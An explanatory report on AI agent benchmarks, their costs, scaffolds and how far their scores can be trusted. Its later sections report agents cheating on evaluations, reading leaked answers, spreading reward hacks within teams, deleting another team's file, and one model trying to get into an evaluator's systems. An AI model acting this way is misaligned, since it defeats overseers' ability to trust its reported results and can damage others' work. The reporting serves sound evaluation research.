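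Gemini 2.0 Flash was on HAL's frontier most often, on seven benchmarks, but that doesn't make it the best model. The frontier starts from using no agent, which costs nothing and solves nothing, so the first agent on it is always the one with the lowest cost per success, however often it fails. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for Claude Opus 4.1. When Kapoor and colleagues measured cost in tokens instead of dollars, Opus 4.1 was on the frontier on three of its eight benchmarks, up from one.

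HAL also compared the same models at lower and higher reasoning effort. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more effort didn't raise accuracy. The paper's abstract describes this as effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. Even if none were ties, a count of 21 or more would occur about one time in five if effort made no difference, so this is weak evidence that more reasoning lowers accuracy. The "high" setting for Anthropic's models was also only 4,096 tokens.

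Newer models have replaced all nine, and Princeton has paused adding models to the leaderboard while it works on measuring reliability. HAL is now mainly useful for its method and as a record of 2025.

### Difficult computer tasks in mid-2026

Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 difficult tasks in seven fields, which agents do mostly by writing code and typing commands. At its launch, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 passed 33.8%, a difference of less than half a task. But GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 40% less and used about half as many tokens. On the benchmark's cost chart, all three GPT-5.6 models are on the frontier and Fable 5 is not. The GPT models ran in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, and the Claude models in Anthropic's, Claude Code, so the results reflect both the models and their scaffolds.

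GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of these models, did much better on the older and easier Terminal-Bench 2.1. It scored 75.7% there, or 90% of Fable 5's score, compared with 14.3% on version 3.0, or 42% of Fable 5's. A buyer who tests agents only on easy tasks may therefore wrongly conclude that a cheap model is also nearly as good as an expensive one on harder tasks.

Snorkel AI (2026) found an even larger price difference on a programming benchmark in July. GPT-5.6 Sol's output tokens cost an average of $0.99, a third of Fable 5's $2.98. These figures leave out input tokens, which can make up most of an agent's bill. Terminal-Bench has since released version 4.0, whose leaderboard lists cost and tokens next to each agent's score.

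### Everyday tasks in late 2026

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) tested 19 models in five scaffolds between 7 November and 2 December 2026, with 84,600 runs in total. Its 100 tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million personal-assistant requests, such as checking a bill or planning a trip. A typical request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files, some outdated or contradictory. To pass, an agent must meet every requirement for correctness and safety.

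The table shows nine of the models, with results averaged over scaffolds and effort settings.

| | Success rate | Passed all three runs | Cost per run | Cost per success | Failed a safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | $1.10 | $1.76 | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | $0.83 | $1.34 | 12.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | $0.19 | $0.31 | 9.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | $0.56 | $0.95 | 9.5% |
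| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | $0.46 | $0.78 | 20.6% |
| Hy4 | 49.3% | 27.9% | $0.085 | $0.17 | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | $0.32 | $0.68 | 16.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 37.0% | 17.0% | $0.024 | $0.06 | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | $0.014 | $0.07 | 20.6% |

GPT-6.1 Sol came within 1.1 percentage points of GPT-6 Astra for about a sixth of the cost. The researchers estimated these costs from token counts and list prices, excluding the cost of grading and infrastructure. Koc (2026) announced an earlier version of the results, covering 12 models and 53,100 runs, on 24 November in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported costs from that version in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*. They were $1.01 a run for GPT-6 Astra and $0.17 for GPT-6.1 Sol, almost the same ratio.

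Each agent attempted each task three times at each effort setting. GPT-6 Astra passed all three runs on 48.8% of tasks and at least one on 75.1%, so it passed some runs and failed others on about a quarter of tasks. Ranking agents by how often they pass all three runs also changes the order slightly. GPT-6.2 Astra had a lower overall success rate than GPT-6.1 Sol but passed all three runs slightly more often.

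Safety matters more for the choice between cheap and expensive models. GPT-6.1 Sol failed a safety requirement about as often as GPT-6 Astra, but Qwen 3.8 Flash, which had the lowest cost per success, did so in 26% of its runs. Across all models, 11.2% of the runs that met every correctness requirement still failed on safety. In one task about freight charges, 40% of runs recommended a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or something similar. A safety failure can also be an omission rather than an unsafe act. In another task, 76% of runs failed a requirement that an agent could fail just by leaving a child's school pickup out of its plan.

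The strict grading also lowers the scores. One task asked for a restaurant recommendation and the files that supported it. The agents picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 runs, which would have been enough for someone who only wanted the recommendation. But only 220 runs passed, and 518 failed just because they didn't name all the necessary files.

Another weakness is that GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own work. When people checked a sample of its verdicts, they agreed with 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. One wrong verdict can change the result of a whole task, so these errors could raise or lower scores. The researchers didn't have people grade complete submissions, which would have been a better test of whether the judge favoured itself. A lead of a point or two on ShellBench therefore means little, but a sixfold difference in cost is much too large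 for grading errors to explain.

### How much the scaffold changes

With a poor scaffold, a model can fail most of the tasks it could otherwise solve. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model GLM 5.1 on the same 350 real software problems in two versions of the OpenClaw scaffold. The model solved 19.3% of the problems in the basic version, where it had to write out its change as a patch (a text file listing the lines to add and remove). It solved 71.2% in the full version, where it edited the files directly and a program produced the patch.

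In the basic version, 69% of the patches couldn't be applied, because even a small mistake, such as a wrong line number, makes a patch unusable. Most of the gap therefore comes from the model's difficulty with a file format, so a tester who saw only the 19.3% would badly underestimate its ability to fix software.

The researchers then compared seven working scaffolds with three models, running every combination three times. Four of the scaffolds gave these success rates and total costs for the 350 problems:

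| | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1%, $389 | 62.8%, $104 | 81.7%, $36 |
| OpenClaw | 71.2%, $338 | 60.9%, $87 | 79.8%, $50 |
| nanobot | 68.7%, $525 | 52.5%, $175 | 79.6%, $78 |
| GenericAgent | 62.9%, $86 | 38.5%, $39 | 71.5%, $12 |

The best and worst scaffolds were about 10 points apart with GLM and DeepSeek, and 24 points apart with Qwen. Nanobot never scored higher than Hermes Agent and cost more with every model, partly because it reused less of its input from the cache. GenericAgent was the cheapest, but its savings may not be worthwhile. With DeepSeek, Hermes Agent cost $24 more than GenericAgent and solved about 36 more problems, or roughly $0.67 for each additional problem.

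Testing every combination is expensive, so Zheng and colleagues also selected 80 problems that give similar results for about a quarter of the cost. On six combinations that they hadn't used to select the problems, scores on the short and full versions differed by at most 1.7 points.

On ShellBench, the scaffold mattered much less than the model overall. For a typical model, the best scaffold scored 8.3 points above the worst, while for a typical scaffold, the gap between the best and worst models was 47.9 points. But among the five highest-scoring models, the scaffold made a difference of 9.6 points and the model only 7.9, so a buyer choosing among them should compare scaffolds too. This doesn't show that scaffolds matter more for strong models, because picking the top five guarantees that their scores are close.

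The choice of scaffold also affected cost. GPT-6 Astra cost $0.60 a run in the Pi scaffold and $1.94 in OpenClaw, and it scored slightly higher in Pi (65.3% against 62.4%). Several OpenClaw maintainers co-wrote ShellBench, so this result doesn't favour their own product. Models didn't always do best in their own company's scaffold. Claude Fable 5.2 did better in Hermes than in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-6.1 Sol did better in Hermes than in OpenAI's Codex.

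HAL compared scaffolds built for a single benchmark with a generalist scaffold that used the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. The specialized scaffolds were more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software problems. The generalist scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

The specialist scaffold's lead on CORE-Bench didn't last. Its best result on the leaderboard is 51.1%, with Claude Opus 4.1, for $412. Princeton researchers later ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, a general programming scaffold. It scored 77.8% for $87, a far higher score than the same model got in the specialist scaffold. The score rose to 95.5% after the researchers corrected grading errors by hand, and they now consider the benchmark solved. A specialist scaffold can therefore do worse than a general one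 when a stronger model arrives.

Small tests do not reliably show which scaffold is best. *FrontierHarness Eval*, a test by the vendor Runta, ran the Kimi K3 model in 12 configurations, with pass rates from 50.0% to 66.7%. Each configuration had only 30 runs, so chance could easily produce a range that wide. The reported costs are also hard to interpret. They have a median of $1.05 to $18.34 per task but only $0.06 to $0.29 per successful task, even though at least half the runs succeeded in every configuration.

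### When a small budget hides ability

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and stop agents too early. McFadyen and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without. When a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary so the agent could keep going.

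Scaling curves of the results show the average score at every token budget. A run that first finds the right answer after 2 million tokens counts as a failure at any smaller budget and as a success from 2 million up, even if the agent later replaces that answer with a wrong one.

The gains from larger budgets are easier to compare after allowing for how much each budget grew. The last column divides the average gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget:

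| | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

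McFadyen and colleagues say the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, have little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. They conclude this about TerminalBench mostly because they raised its budget by only about a third. All six models were still improving at the limit, and at that rate a tenfold budget increase would add about nine points, though this estimate is very uncertain. On HealthBench, a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference.

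More money can't help an agent once it stops producing new answers. When agents received no feedback, at least 92% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the agent kept giving essentially the same answer. On TerminalBench, about a third of runs used up all their tokens.

Larger budgets also revealed more of the progress between model generations. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks tested here, including a set of hacking challenges. On five, they were also more consistent on the tasks they could solve. They used fewer output tokens per solution on only four.

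Even within cybersecurity, the value of extra spending depends on the task. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but more expensive runs didn't necessarily do better on a benchmark where agents investigated security incidents. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on that second benchmark and cost less than some other models.

ShellBench suggests that HAL's result on reasoning effort is out of date. Of its 19 models, 18 scored higher at their highest effort setting than at their lowest. The exception was Gemini 4 Carbon, which fell from 60.4% to 56.3%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.8% to 48.9%. For three models, the lowest setting turned reasoning off, which makes a gain less surprising. The ranking also changed with effort, as GPT-6.2 Astra was fifth at the lowest setting, with 50.5%, and first at the highest, with 66.4%.

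### Which rankings survive?

Counting cost tends not to erase large performance gaps between models. In Claw-SWE-Bench, the three models ranked in the same order under all seven scaffolds. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the newest of the three, came first and cost less than second-placed GLM 5.1 under every scaffold.

Small leads in success rate often aren't worth their cost. On ShellBench's average results, only four of the 19 models are on the frontier: Qwen 3.8 Flash, Hy4, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Replacing Hy4 with GPT-6.1 Sol costs about $0.87 for each additional success. Replacing GPT-6.1 Sol with GPT-6 Astra costs about $83, assuming the 1.1-point lead is real, and few everyday chores are worth that much. Claude Fable 5.2 has the second-highest success rate but isn't on the frontier.

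Rankings of scaffolds are even less stable. In ShellBench's November results, Claude Code had the lowest average of the five scaffolds. By December, with seven more models in the test, Codex's average was slightly lower than Claude Code's.

Ranking by cost per success alone would also be a mistake, because it would put Qwen 3.8 Flash first, and that model fails 63% of the time and often breaks safety requirements. The cost of checking the work can also make a more expensive model better value. At its highest effort, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 66.4% of the time for $0.77 a run. If a person has to check every run, it is better value than GPT-6.1 Sol once a check costs more than about $7, or at most $11 if GPT-6.1 Sol also runs at its highest effort. A check would have to cost about $50 for the original leader, GPT-6 Astra, to beat GPT-6.1 Sol on the average results.

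## Are agents cheaper than people, and does progress come from spending more?

Agents usually cost far less than people on the software tasks they can complete. It is less clear how much of their progress comes from spending more on each task. Two analyses of data from METR reached opposite conclusions.

The cost of running agents on the longest tasks has grown, but that doesn't necessarily make them worse value, because people also cost more on longer tasks. If an agent used to spend $2 on tasks that take a person one hour and now spends $16 on tasks that take a person eight hours, it still costs $2 per hour of human work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) credits the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with pointing out that the comparison with human cost matters, even when a new ability is expensive at first.

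### Ord's hourly cost

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) proposes measuring an agent's cost per hour of human work. He takes the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) and divides it by that length. The hourly cost stays the same if horizons and costs both triple every year, but if costs grow faster than horizons, the best agents become less competitive with people even as they take on longer work.

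Ord couldn't use METR's total spending, because METR keeps agents running past the point where more money helps, sometimes far past it. He worked instead from a METR chart of the time horizon each model reaches at each level of spending per task, and marked two points on each curve:

- The sweet spot is where the hourly cost is lowest. Below it, doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon, and above it, the horizon less than doubles.
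- The saturation point is where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary.

At the task lengths where they were cheapest per hour, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with at least $120 for a human software engineer. Costs rose steeply on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it would fail half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as the engineer.

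Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend depends partly on growth in spending that can't last. If so, practical uses of agents will fall further and further behind the published horizons.

Ord was cautious about the dollar figures. METR had based its cost estimates for OpenAI's reasoning models on o1, an older and expensive model, and he thought the true figures might be several times lower. At September 2026 list prices, o3's output tokens cost less than a seventh as much as o1's. If o3's total cost falls in the same proportion, its hourly cost drops from $350 to about $47 at its full horizon, and from $40 to about $5 at its sweet spot. The trend would also weaken, because it relied on a handful of models and OpenAI's were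 the expensive ones.

### What the runs cost

A later reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs to compare what models and people cost on the same tasks. It estimated each run's cost from the number of tokens and the model's prices on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models. The comparison covered each model's successful runs on tasks about as long as that model's 50% horizon. The best models typically cost about 3% as much as a person, and that share hadn't risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

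The two analyses disagree mainly because METR's chart shows spending limits rather than typical spending. At each limit, METR counts every unfinished run as a failure and fits a time horizon to all the tasks, short and long. Above about $10, raising the limit mostly helps GPT-5 finish tasks of four to 16 hours, and those successes raise its fitted horizon. Ord's method divides a limit high enough to pay for these long tasks by a horizon of only an hour or two.

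GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only with a spending limit above $10. Across models, the reply estimated that Ord's method gives hourly costs 9 to 64 times those of the median successful run near the horizon. Because this error varies so much between models, it could produce a false trend or hide a real one.

Failed runs explain much less of the disagreement. Neither Ord's hourly cost nor the 3% figure is a cost per success, because Ord doesn't divide by the success rate and the 3% covers only runs that succeeded. At a 50% success rate, the buyer also pays for one failure per success. If failures cost the same as successes, the agent's cost rises from 3% of a person's to 6%. If they cost five times as much, it rises to 18%. The agent would be as expensive as a person only if failures cost about 32 times as much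 as successes.

When the reply included failed runs, the median cost rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive. It changed little for most other models. There was still no upward trend, although a median can hide a few very expensive runs.

A second test, which avoids that problem, measured how long a task an agent could complete at least half the time if a company limited its spending to a fixed fraction of the human cost. That horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no limit and with limits as low as 1/32 of the human cost. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, 1/32 is $3.75 per hour of human work. The limit applies to failed runs too, so if no run costs more than 1/32 of the human cost and half of them succeed, each success costs at most 1/16, or about 6%. So on METR's tasks, the growth in horizons does not come from agents spending a larger share of what a person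 would cost.

The 3% figure is less certain than the trend. Agents may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for them. METR's human times also come from newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers when working on METR's own software. If that gap held generally, an agent that costs 3% as much as a newcomer would cost 15% to 54% as much as an experienced employee at the same wage. One equally expensive failure per success would double this to between 30% and 108%, before adding the cost of checking which runs succeeded. An agent could therefore cost far less than a new contractor but save little compared with someone who knows the code.

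### Why spending more soon stops helping

Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. As spending rises, agents solve many problems cheaply and then get stuck, while people's results keep improving for longer.

So spending on agents can be a poor guide to their value. A company should keep spending until another dollar brings in only one more dollar of value. Cunningham shows that if, at that point, 10% more spending on agents adds 1% to the value they produce, their total value is ten times their cost. If 10% more spending on people adds 5%, their work is worth twice what it costs. Agents could therefore produce much of a company's value while taking a small share of its budget.

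METR's expenditure horizon is the budget above which people are better value than agents. Unlike a time horizon, which is based on whether attempts pass or fail, it is based on how much improvement each level of spending produces. It can also include the cost of experiments as well as tokens and wages.

### The NanoGPT trial

In July 2026, METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, setting 82 successive records. In an April 2026 note, METR counted four recent records credited to AI agents.

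To estimate the cost of human progress, the researchers interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. Together, these records took about 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours spent on other records from the code and discussions, then scaled up its estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. That gave about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

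The true cost could be much higher. One contributor reported spending about 500 further hours on thinking and discussion over a year in which he set 18 records, or about 28 hours per record. The two contributors reported an average of 24 hours per record for the six records, so including the extra time would roughly double the estimate.

Six models then worked alone from record 78, set in March 2026, when training took 85.56 seconds. Each run lasted up to five days, and METR spent up to $10,000 on it, including model calls and processor time. A person would be expected to gain about 4% for $10,000. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gave them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. The other four models had lower horizons, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 at zero.

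When METR re-ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times, the gains that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had appeared to make during their runs disappeared. Training times vary slightly from one attempt to the next, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will sometimes keep one that was fast only by chance.

Some of the remaining gains were of little use. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting. He described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs", but praised GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data. He rejected a change that stopped updating part of the model just before the model reached the target, because the change was fitted too closely to this one test.

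The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120 and reverses the order of the two models. The $14,400 figure also exceeds the $10,000 limit for a run, so it is presumably based on the assumption that the agent would have made no further progress. METR's measurements of the agents' gains are more reliable than the dollar horizons.

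The comparison may be unfair to the agents in two ways. METR gave each agent constant access to 32 processors, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. With a more careful scaffold, the runs could have cost much less, though METR doesn't expect this to change the horizons dramatically, because the agents' gains levelled off. The starting code also included improvements by other agents, which left fewer easy ones to find.

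At an expenditure horizon of $3,300, the agent and a person achieve the same result for the same money, so using the agent saves nothing. The saving is largest at some smaller budget. Suppose an agent gains 1% for $500 and then nothing more, while a person would charge $2,500 for the same gain. The horizon would be $2,500, but a company could stop the agent at $500 and save $2,000. METR notes that the horizon and the largest saving become similar when an agent's gains level off sharply.

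The trial left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...*. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored twice as high as Opus 4.8 on a different benchmark, Frontier-Bench, at a lower cost per task, and that it wastes less effort on dead ends. Fewer dead ends would save more here than cheaper tokens, because experiments made up most of the cost. The trial also didn't test people working with agents, which could be cheaper than either alone.

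### Old abilities get cheaper while new ones cost more

Reaching a given level of performance has quickly become cheaper, but running the best-performing model has often become more expensive. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of running models on three benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best performance at their price, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 per year. The cost of running the top-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year.

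The price of computing at a given quality can fall while the cost of setting a new record rises. If that price falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

The researchers also estimated how much of the progress went with higher spending. They measured how fast scores rose each year, on a log-odds scale, and then measured it again while holding the cost of running the benchmark constant. The last column shows how much of the yearly improvement disappeared:

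| | Yearly fall in the price of a fixed score | 90% confidence interval | Improvement linked to higher spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 48% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 15% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | 19% |

About half of the progress on the science questions came with higher spending, but most of the progress on the other two benchmarks came without it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts, improved mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of running a model. But these findings are correlations, and they depend on which models the researchers include. Among only the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant made no difference to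 the trend.

SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the three that tests agents, and its estimates use 13 data points. The interval is wide enough to include the price of a fixed score rising by almost half each year. These figures are therefore much better evidence about models answering questions than about agents doing long tasks.

Other estimates of the fall in prices are much higher. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, an analysis of two programming benchmarks, implies a 64-fold fall each year. Part of the difference may come from the period it covers, which starts with GPT-4 in 2023, when prices may have been falling unusually fast. The rate also depends on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

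After accounting for cheaper hardware and stronger competition, they attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gave that estimate half the weight in a combined measure of efficiency progress.

The price of reaching a fixed score also leaves out one kind of progress. METR notes that new models often reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. The price of such a score can only start to fall once some model has reached it.

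A new record doesn't have to cost more. In late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra reached the top score on ShellBench at its highest effort setting, for about 30% less per run than the earlier GPT-6 Astra cost on average.

Falling prices also weaken Ord's conclusion about practical use. Epoch AI points out that every model in his analysis was among the best when it came out, so the analysis doesn't show how cheap the same ability became later. On FrontierMath, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

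At that rate, even Ord's original figure of $350 an hour for o3 would fall to the engineer's $120 in about six to eight months. Each further tripling of the initial hourly cost would add about the same delay. The lag Ord describes could therefore grow only if the hourly cost of the newest agents keeps rising, and METR's run data shows no sign of that.

Epoch warns that the fall in prices may slow, and that benchmarks may exaggerate it. Cheaper models trained to imitate the output of larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks but fail more easily on other tasks. A buyer who switches to a cheaper model with the same score may therefore get a less reliable agent.

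## How far can the scores be trusted?

A benchmark score can come out too high when the agent can get at the answers, the agent takes a shortcut the testers didn't intend, or the tests pass bad work. It can come out too low when the answer key is wrong, a website blocks the agent, or the scaffold breaks.

These errors can raise a weak agent's score and lower a strong one's, making the two look more alike than they are. Suppose a benchmark passes 10% of bad attempts and fails 10% of good ones. An agent that really succeeds 20% of the time would score 26%, and one that really succeeds 95% of the time would score 86%. More runs don't fix this. If a task has a wrong answer key, a good agent will fail it every time, so the task looks like one the agent can't do.

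### Leaked answers

Sometimes the agent's prompt contains the answers. τ-bench's official code includes a "few-shot" agent, which gets sample conversations to imitate. After paying for a full set of runs, Kapoor and colleagues found that some of the samples were real tasks from the benchmark, so they left the agent out of their results.

When researchers at Princeton University audited the scaffold they used for GAIA, they found that the agent had access to a folder containing the answers. In many runs, it had also gone straight to a website with a copy of them. The researchers removed the answers from the folder and blocked the common sites that host them, but they couldn't cut off the internet because many GAIA questions require browsing. The final version of their reliability study includes these fixes. The HAL leaderboard's GAIA scores from 2025 came from the same scaffold, so leaks may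 have inflated them.

Older evidence suggests that leaks and shortcuts seldom changed a score by much. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its logs and found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, although attempts were much more common. On SWE-bench Verified, no model passed the tests without a real fix on more than five of 498 tasks. But on a set of hacking challenges, only o3 and GPT-5, two of the newest models in the sample, succeeded by finding solutions online. Today's agents are much better at searching and hacking than either of them.

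### Cheating

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In June it found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it couldn't give a reliable time horizon. The estimate depends almost entirely on how the cheating runs count:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
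| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

Counting these runs as failures may underrate the agent, because it might have been able to solve the tasks without cheating. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It believes, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors, which makes the highest figure implausible.

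More than one model cheats. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. If an agent appeared to pass half of its runs on such tasks, removing 16% of the successes would lower its rate from 50% to 42%. Metavert concludes that cheating inflates METR's horizons, but METR normally counts detected cheating as failure, so only the cheating that its reviewers missed should affect the published figures.

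Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, testing 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Gemini 4 Neon, a newer Google model, cheated in 8.0%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

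Each rate is an average over the scenarios, so Claude Fable 5.2 could be cheating almost every time in one scenario out of 25, or about one time in 25 in every scenario.

Gray Swan also counts behaviour that wouldn't necessarily raise a benchmark score. For example, one agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates are therefore a better guide to how an agent might behave at work than to how much cheating inflates its scores elsewhere.

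Cheating rates also depend on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone is therefore weak evidence of how often it would cheat in a team.

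Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat on hacking tasks at least some of the time, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI thinks the way developers train a model matters more. In one test, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

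### Tests that pass bad work

An agent can also pass a task it hasn't done, without cheating, because the test checks too little. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out that τ-bench counts empty responses as successes. In some airline tasks, the policy requires the agent to refuse the request, so the database should stay unchanged and an agent that does nothing can pass. Across the benchmarks they examined, they found that faults in tasks and grading could make performance estimates wrong by up to 100% in relative terms, so an agent that really succeeds 30% of the time could score 60%.

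For software, METR (2026) measured how much bad work the tests let through. It asked four maintainers of three open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into their project, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

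Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 68%, so that an agent with 34% of its patches merged would score 50%. After this adjustment, the agents scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the automated tests.

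Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The test score rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly changed. Many of the remaining patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality.

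The study doesn't show that agents can't write acceptable patches, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. METR expects that better prompts would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and newer benchmarks such as FrontierCode grade patches on whether a maintainer would merge them. METR also found that merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

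### Tests that fail good work

Wrong answer keys can affect a large part of a benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because of errors. Scores on the full set therefore partly measure how well agents matched a faulty key. Princeton University reports that almost every model had better safety and predictability scores on the remaining 26 tasks.

SWE-bench Verified had the same problem, even though three software developers had checked each of its 500 tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't reliably solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

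- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded a particular way of solving the problem. One required a function with a specific name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description left out.
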